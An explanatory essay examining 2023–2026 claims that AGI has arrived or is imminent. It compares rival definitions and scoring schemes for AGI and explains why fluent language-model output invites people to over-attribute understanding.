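# Claims that AGI has arrived or is imminent, and the gap between language-model fluency and human cognition

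## What has been claimed, and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, human-level cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about the exact criterion, which is part of why they disagree about whether AGI exists. The dispute concerns language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers train these networks to predict the next piece of text and then, in most cases, train them further with feedback and reinforcement learning. Since 2023, a number of company leaders and academics have claimed that language models already have general intelligence or soon will. Critics think these people have mistaken fluent text and high test scores for the flexible understanding that humans have, which is grounded in, or connected to, the things that words are about. Defenders answer that cognitive science cannot yet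 explain how human minds ground their own knowledge, so the critics are holding machines to a standard that nobody can state.

### How engineers make a language model

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the process in stages, and most of the slogans on both sides come from looking at only one stage.

Engineers begin with a very large body of text, nowadays often with images and sound added, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it turns input into output, so as to lower a quantity called cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens it is

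L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The penalty at each position in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. The overall penalty is the average across the text. Engineers call this stage of training pretraining. When it ends they freeze the weights, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations with people. To produce text, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

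A pretrained model continues text and won't necessarily answer a question, so developers train it further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and a reward derived from their preferences shifts the weights towards the kind of output they liked. The reward can also come from other sources, such as whether code passes its tests. Lin stresses that all this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the trained behaviour is not a separate layer that could be removed to leave a neutral model.

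Finally, a company wraps the model in other software, such as standing instructions, search, filters, saved conversations and tools. When the model's output is formatted as a tool request, the software runs the tool and feeds the result into the next input, and the cycle repeats. In a test, the software around the model is called the harness, and it can matter as much as the model does. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that connected a code-writing model to the online databases of a US biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

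The complaint that a language model "only predicts the next word" correctly describes the pretraining objective and each single run of the model inside a finished product. It leaves open what the network had to learn in order to predict well. Suppose the training text contains many worked additions. A network could lower its penalty on the final digits by storing the sums in the text or by learning a procedure that adds. The penalty on those sums might be the same either way, and only new sums or an examination of the network's internal workings could tell the two apart. The complaint therefore cannot show that models lack understanding. This doesn't much help those who think models do understand, since the fact that a network could have learned a general procedure is no evidence that it did.

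Even people who think AGI is here admit that it is poorly understood. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who co-authored the best-known academic claim that AGI already exists, told Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, "We do not understand why we were successful."

### The claims so far

The current series of claims began in 2023. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes three claims of differing strength that people were already making. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that year that the newest models showed "sparks" of AGI. Other researchers predicted that AI would broadly outperform humans within about a decade. A few said that current models already were AGIs. The "sparks" claim is the most cautious of the three, because a system can show signs of general intelligence without having it.

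In late September 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "AGI has been achieved internally". He may have been joking, and he took it back within hours (Marcus, 2023, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*). The first sustained argument that AGI had arrived came in October, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They predicted that decades from now people will recognise the models of 2023 as "the first true examples of AGI", much as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued from the models' breadth, saying that the models covered almost any topic, did many kinds of task, handled several media and dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from a description or a few examples.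 They acknowledged that the same models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong.

Some critics scorned the essay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's promises, placed it among failed announcements going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently expected computer vision to be solved in a summer. A podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

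In February 2026 the claim appeared in *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. The four authors come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, and their piece was an invited Comment that weighs existing evidence, chiefly the behaviour of the models. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, gave Erika Johnson the conclusion in one sentence: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLM stands for large language model.)

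On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said that in a few years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, "and I think it might be about this model". A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without any such hedging that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 to come.

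Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported his claim that the AGI era has begun by citing Astra's near-perfect headline result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The foundation that runs the test called the result meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which seems at odds with the announcement by his own company's president.

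By November the term had changed to "superintelligence". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs an AI business, wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models were clearly going to be able to automate all of AI research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Wang meant this as a warning.

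Superintelligence usually means ability well beyond the human level, so on an ordinary reading Musk's claim is stronger than any of the AGI claims before it. The evidence for it is impressive but narrow. Two organisations that maintain software for checking proofs line by line certified the result within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Since no accepted proof existed, the model can't have copied one from its training data. But Claude did not work alone. Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude got ahead of him, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics is also a field in which software can check an answer exactly, and Lin observes that systems that pair a model with an automatic checker are strongest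 where the criteria are explicit and weaker where people dispute them. The proof therefore supports a very high estimate of what such systems can do in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about the other abilities that the word "general" covers.

The claims give different dates for AGI's arrival. If AGI existed in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said, then nobody created it in September 2026. Brockman and Huang can also be right only if they mean something different by "AGI".

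### Arrival and imminence

An arrival claim is a claim that an existing system is already AGI, and an imminence claim is a claim that someone will build AGI within a few years. The newest prominent imminence claim comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was speaking of about 2030. He has since moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments and economists to pay attention, which is a reason to treat his wording with some care.

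Claims that AGI has arrived need different evidence from claims that it is imminent. An arrival claim requires a criterion and a system that meets it, which anyone with access to the system can check. An imminence claim requires a criterion, a trend, and some reason to think the trend will continue through whatever obstacles remain. It can be true even if every arrival claim so far is false. Hassabis seems to hold this position. He says that today's systems still lack continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, and that AGI will require all three. Anyone who accepts his forecast on his authority therefore has some reason to doubt Huang's claim that AGI has arrived.

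Some statements fall between claiming that AGI has arrived and claiming that it is imminent. Wang's "is arriving" could describe something that has partly happened or something that is about to. In such cases, it helps to look at what the speaker says is still missing. Wang named "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and said that intelligence was no longer the obstacle. This suggests he thinks the hard part is over, so his claim is closer to saying that AGI has arrived than his wording implies.

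### Three propositions that people run together

The arguments over these claims mix three propositions, each of which could be true or false whatever the truth of the others:

- Over-reading: people have read more into fluent text and test scores than these can support.
- Missing ingredient: language models lack something that human cognition has.
- Unexplained human case: nobody can yet say what that something is in humans.

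The most widely supported view is that people read too much into test scores and fluent language. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the excitement about Astra "moves far too quickly" from particular tests to talk of an era. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, complained of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning an evaluation with slightly different prompts or software until it produces a peak score. Defenders of the claim that AGI has arrived accept the general point too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned their readers not to confuse linguistic fluency with intelligence, and noted that people tend to assume a mind behind any grammatical reply. Hardly anyone, then, thinks that fluency is proof of AGI. The disagreement is over how much evidence remains after allowing fairly for fluency and inflated scores. Chen and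 colleagues think there is plenty, and more than we require before crediting another person with general intelligence.

People who think current AI systems lack something essential disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk by pointing to the physical world. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can drive itself in all conditions despite "billions of hours of training data" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Lin says models lack a body, learning that continues during use, and a stable internal state, but grants that they show real functional understanding in bounded domains. Hassabis's list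 overlaps with Lin's, but he treats the gaps as engineering problems that will take a few more years to solve.

Which of these lists is right matters because a new training method might give models continuous learning, but more text will not help if they need a body. Something the models lack may also turn out to be unnecessary for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form their own goals, in a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. But they compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They and their critics could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree on this point, because the dispute is about what general intelligence requires.

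Defenders argue that because nobody can explain how humans think, critics are applying a standard nobody can state. Some of the firmest critics agree that human thinking is unexplained. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher replying to Chen and colleagues in the same discussion, wrote that "we don't understand how *we* do it". He still calls language models unintelligent, because he thinks we know enough about how engineers built them to see that they do not work as we do. Vannacci (2026) takes a similar line in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* subtitled "only one is a black box", arguing that the known mechanism of text generation is enough to explain what the models do, without any appeal to understanding. This is hard to reconcile with Bergen's remark about not knowing why the systems succeed. Engineers know the objective and the procedure, but it is much less clear what the trained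 network computes.

Not knowing how the human ability works does not by itself refute the critics. A doctor can establish that a patient has lost the sense of smell without a complete theory of smelling, because the patient fails tests that other people pass. Similarly, a critic who can point to such a failure, or to a relevant difference in how the system works, has an argument even if nobody can explain the human ability. The defenders' reply works against a critic who can do neither but still insists that "real" understanding is absent. It also creates a problem for the defenders, because if nobody can state the standard, nobody can justifiably announce that a machine has met it. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she sees "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by.

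### What a judge of such a claim has to settle

Someone faced with the next announcement can break these propositions into narrower questions and take them in this order:

1. Which definition of AGI is the speaker using, and would the system meet a different one?
2. What does fluent language show about a system's other abilities, such as reasoning or social understanding?
3. How did the testers arrive at the score: with what harness, how many attempts, and against which group of people?
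4. Does the test measure the ability it is named for?
5. Is good behaviour enough to establish intelligence, or does it matter how the system produces it?
6. What would connect a model's words to the things they are about, and does any existing model have that connection?
7. How much do cognitive scientists know about the same connection in people?
8. If the claim concerns the future, what supports the date?

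## Establishing which definition of AGI a claim uses

Nobody can check the statement "this is AGI" until the speaker says what would make it false. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, test or threshold in their claims about Astra. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

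To make such a claim checkable, a speaker has to fix four things:

- the range of tasks the system must handle
- how well it must do them
- which people serve as the comparison
- whether it must also learn, act without supervision or have a body

Ordinary phrases leave most of the definition open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and asks which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human level" can't serve in a theoretical definition at all. Someone judging a claim can still use a named group doing named tasks as a yardstick, even if no theory singles it out.

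A fully specified claim might read: "Astra, working alone for a day, does the ordinary work of a translator, an accountant and a programmer at least as well as the median person in each trade." This is less dramatic than "AGI has arrived", but it is specific enough to be true or false.

The claim also has to be about one system. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The AGI Society rightly refuses to credit Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's models.

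Participants in this dispute rely mainly on five definitions of AGI. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence, published theirs in 2007. OpenAI included one in its 2018 charter, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed another in 2019. Google DeepMind published its definition in a 2023 paper on levels of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of the five.

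| Definition | Tasks | Level | Comparison group | Learning, autonomy, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment a computer could simulate | A score with no pass mark | None | Rewards learning; no body |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most economically valuable work" | Better than humans | "Humans" | "Highly autonomous"; body left open |
| Chollet | A stated range of unfamiliar tasks | Skill gained for a given amount of knowledge and experience | People, in the ARC-AGI tests | Learning is what he measures |
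| DeepMind, "competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 50th percentile | Skilled adults | Learning new skills; no body |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | 100% | A well-educated adult | Lasting memory; no body |

### Universal intelligence and the efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one sentence, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is

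Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, defined by its rule for choosing actions. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. E is the set of all environments a computer program could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ.

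The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, but an agent needs some success in complicated ones to approach the maximum.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates environment μ, so establishing it requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and K depends on the choice of programming language. Researchers can sample environments instead, and the AGI Society lists one such attempt, a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically.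 Even a good estimate would not show whether AGI has arrived, because the formula includes no threshold for it. Someone would have to test people in the same environments and decide how close a system's score must be to theirs.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against the whole idea of AGI. It argues that a definition covering everything computable is infeasible, and that one based on humans isn't truly general because human abilities are specialised. The first objection seems right to me, because no finite system could do well at everything.

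The objection to an all-inclusive definition of AGI therefore holds, but the objection to a definition based on human abilities relies on too strict a reading of "general". In this dispute, the word has usually meant about as broad as a person's abilities.

Chollet measures something else. Two programs may reach the same chess rating, one after ten million practice games and the other after a thousand. A definition based on performance ranks them equally, whereas Chollet counts the second as far more intelligent. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, his formula amounts to

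intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. A language model has read much of the internet, which makes the denominator very large, so a high exam score counts for little. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better.

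Chollet's quantities also depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He uses the ARC-AGI puzzles as a practical substitute. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. Astra has since done far better on a newer version. Comparing models with people is still awkward, because nobody knows how to measure what evolution built into a newborn in the same units as a model's training data.

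### Economic definitions and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Measuring "most" by occupations, hours worked or wages paid would give different results. It matters even more whether the work includes nursing, plumbing and construction. If it does, it is hard for a model that only operates a computer to reach "most", however good it is at office work.

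Goldstuck reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous flagship. These are large gains, but the scores give only a rough idea of how far Astra is from meeting the charter's definition, because neither compares it with people doing their jobs, as the definition requires.

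The definition of AGI has also mattered in OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this test because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Profit also depends on factors other than a system's abilities, such as prices and competitors. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

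Having a panel decide whether AGI has arrived is better than relying on a profit figure or an interested party, but the panel still needs a criterion. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone assessing a definition should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict and who may revise it. A company's definition can be correct even if the company profits from it, but it is a poor public standard if the company can also decide when it has been met.

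### Percentiles of skilled people

DeepMind's levels paper sets several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold, and it rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. A "competent" AGI matches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "expert" one matches at least the 90th, and one at the top level outperforms everybody, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. The tasks are non-physical and include metacognitive ones, such as planning, self-evaluation and learning new skills.

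Comparing models with skilled adults makes the test much harder. Most people can't translate a contract from Korean, so a model could beat the average adult at translation and still be worse than almost every working translator. Todd defends the comparison by noting that employers hire specialists for most jobs. The paper placed language models at "emerging" AGI, the lowest level on this scale, and kept them there in its 2025 update.

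"Wide range" is still vague. The paper sorts systems into narrow and general with nothing in between, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this. They propose five levels of generality, with the highest covering the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Under their scheme, two people could agree that a system is broader than a chess program and narrower than a person without arguing about the word "general".

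### Ten domains and one average

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of AGI claims, so the definition has support beyond enthusiasts. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They score an AI on ten domains worth up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

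| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). The total doesn't show the zero for memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A system with perfect marks in the other nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90 but forget every colleague and instruction overnight. "A Definition of AGI" warns that the total could mislead and recommends publishing the whole profile.

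Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total. His objection is that an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = [(1/n) · Σ sᵢ^p]^(1/p)

The sᵢ are the domain scores as fractions of 1, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. At p = 0, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, the weakest domains largely determine the result. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

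GPT-5 falls to 24% on this measure and GPT-4 to 7%. (Fourati starts from a plain total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published table.) He also considers a hypothetical successor whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. Using the table's scores, the plain total would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%.

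The 24% deserves less trust than the argument behind it. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. The result depends heavily on this floor, although he says it is small enough to leave the scores unaffected. Recalculating from the table with a floor of 1% raises GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its final score to about 36%. Yet hardly anyone would notice the difference between a memory that works one time in a million and one that works one time in a hundred. Fourati cites as support GPT-5's score of roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-4's 6% on another hard test, which are close to his figures. I think these two near matches are weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human cognition measure different things.

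The plain total also depends on the choice of domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier version of the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. That version also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging them again would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Within the domains, planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat.

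Dhar and colleagues describe another problem with any average. Two systems can have the same mean score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A user would find them very different, and the mean doesn't show how either will do when the mix of tasks changes. Dhar and colleagues suggest plotting success against difficulty and judging a system by the shape of the curve.

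Developers work around a model's missing memory by feeding it long transcripts or saved notes, and around its unreliable recall by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as the missing abilities, since they fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably count them. So anyone making a claim about "the system" has to specify whether it includes these workarounds.

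Newer scores would make all of this more useful. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper on coevolution still relied on their published table. Anyone can use the method to grade a model and publish the result, so a company that believes it has built AGI could fill in the ten rows for its own system.

### One claim, and one model, under several tests

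Aguilera Briones used rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. His explanation of the claim's appeal is more durable. The claim uses the "well-educated adult" standard from Hendrycks and colleagues but requires success on only "many" tasks, while they require it in all ten domains.

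In a comparison dated 10 September 2026, the AGI Society assesses one model against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. In Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people are paid to do. The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher.

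For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra has results in mathematics, computer use, software engineering and several other fields, but nobody has directly evaluated it on some of the other proposed dimensions. Huang therefore made his claim before the testing was complete, although the missing results are not evidence that Astra would fail.

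A list of tests for AGI may never be complete. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* sets out one proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, in which a human judge invents the tasks instead of using a fixed list. Neither the machine nor the human it competes with learns the tasks in advance, so developers could not train for particular ones, but the result would depend a good deal on the judge's imagination.

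### Who has moved the goalposts

People who say AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, and history gives them some support. Musser recounts that after each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, the field redrew the line between machine and human to keep the two apart. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

Critics can change their test for general intelligence without changing what they mean by it. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but then a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion. Dropping chess as a test corrected a mistake about what counts as evidence of general intelligence. A critic is moving the goalposts, however, if they name a test in advance, see a machine pass it fairly and then refuse to count the result.

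Some of the supposedly new demands are old. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. A sceptic who asks for physical competence today asks for less than Minsky predicted. The recent definitions from DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues have made the goal easier by excluding physical ability.

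Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago, at a low level. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the physicist who coined the term has also said AGI is already here, so the view is not limited to people who sell AI models.

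The charge that companies lower the bar for AGI is easier to document, because some have published their definitions. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be autonomous and to outperform humans at most valuable work. OpenAI's president spoke of the AGI era without showing that Astra meets either condition, and described AGI as a spiritual concept when reporters asked. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, sets an even lower bar, describing "competent AGI" as a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. This definition requires neither generality nor autonomy, so many systems that nobody calls AGI would meet it.

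Sceptics, on the other hand, are many people with different views, and the person who said in 1980 that a machine must play chess well is rarely the one who says now that it must have lasting memory. A fair test of either charge compares what the same person or company wrote before the result with what they say after it.

### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers would rather abandon AGI as a goal than define it better. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Its vagueness encourages bad science, since no experiment can refute a claim without a clear meaning. It also makes choices about values look technical, and lets people pursue goals for money and prestige that have little scientific or social merit. A developer who promises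 a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, and engineers can't properly test a product without stated conditions of use. The paper recommends that the field pursue several specific goals and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because the intermediate abilities it would depend on are not ready. An article in *Science*, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), calls for measuring AI by something other than whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. Dhar and colleagues would keep generality as something to measure and drop "intelligence".

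Hendrycks and colleagues offer their definition of AGI because they think a vague term needs a better one. An ambitious goal can also help a field. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, recalls that in the 1990s people dismissed anyone who talked about building thinking machines as a crank. He says he and others adopted the term AGI because they thought the field needed to be ambitious again.

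A precise definition answers much of the complaint about bad science, since anyone can show that GPT-5 scored zero for memory. It does less to resolve disagreements about values, because someone still has to decide whether planning matters as much as keeping a beat, or whether paid work matters more than unpaid work, and these questions can't be settled by experiment.

Even if researchers gave up AGI as a goal, executives would keep announcing it, and contracts and regulations could still refer to it. Aguilera Briones argues that a government that adopts a company's definition of AGI also lets that company decide when the rules begin to apply.

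## Separating fluent language from the abilities it suggests

Most people first encounter the evidence for AGI when they talk to a chatbot. It answers their questions in good prose, so it seems to know what it is talking about. People routinely judge each other's knowledge the same way, and they are usually right.

### Why fluent text suggests a mind

Language researchers writing in The Conversation explain that listeners automatically build a mental model of a speaker, filling it with the goals, feelings and beliefs that would explain the speaker's words. If a colleague asks you for a ride home, you conclude without being told that she wants to leave, has no car today and thinks you have one. These inferences take no effort, and conversation would be very slow without them.

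Inferring knowledge from fluent language is reliable among people because their words and knowledge usually come from the same source. Someone who can explain how to bleed a radiator has probably done it, or learned from someone who has. A language model learned the wording of such explanations from text, and may or may not have acquired anything else. The listener forms the same mental model of the speaker in either case because the sentence looks the same.

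The researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to continue the words "Peanut butter and pineapples". It wrote that the sweet and savoury flavours go well together, and a reader naturally pictures someone who has tried them. They then asked it to complete a sentence about why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, and it wrote that both have "a nutty flavor". The second test is slightly unfair, because the prompt had already asserted that the combination tastes great, and a person playing along might have written something similar. But the two continuations are equally fluent, and readers can spot the silly one only because they already know about feathers, which is knowledge they would lack on an unfamiliar subject.

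The same habit also misleads people about each other. Listeners often judge speakers with a foreign accent or a stammer to be less intelligent, although neither reflects how well a person thinks.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a model that uses language well must also think well. They note that Alan Turing relied on the same link between language and thought when he proposed his conversational test in 1950. They also describe the reverse mistake, in which a critic sees a model fail at reasoning and concludes that it has not learned much about language either.

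### ELIZA and wishful mnemonics

People took fluent language as a sign of other abilities long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "I" for "you", and put what remained into a template. ELIZA might respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

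ELIZA showed that people need very little prompting to attribute a mind to a program, but this doesn't show that modern language models work the way ELIZA did, only on a larger scale. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights the way anyone can read ELIZA's script and confirm that it contains only keywords and templates.

AI researchers can mislead themselves too. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical names. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND can forget that nobody has shown that it understands anything. McDermott suggested renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it understands.

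McDermott's remedy still works on current vocabulary. A "reasoning model" is a language model that produces a long stretch of intermediate text before its answer, usually because developers rewarded it for solving problems whose answers software could check. This description leaves open whether the model reasons, while the name makes the question look settled. Evidence might still justify the name, since McDermott objected to names adopted before there was evidence for them.

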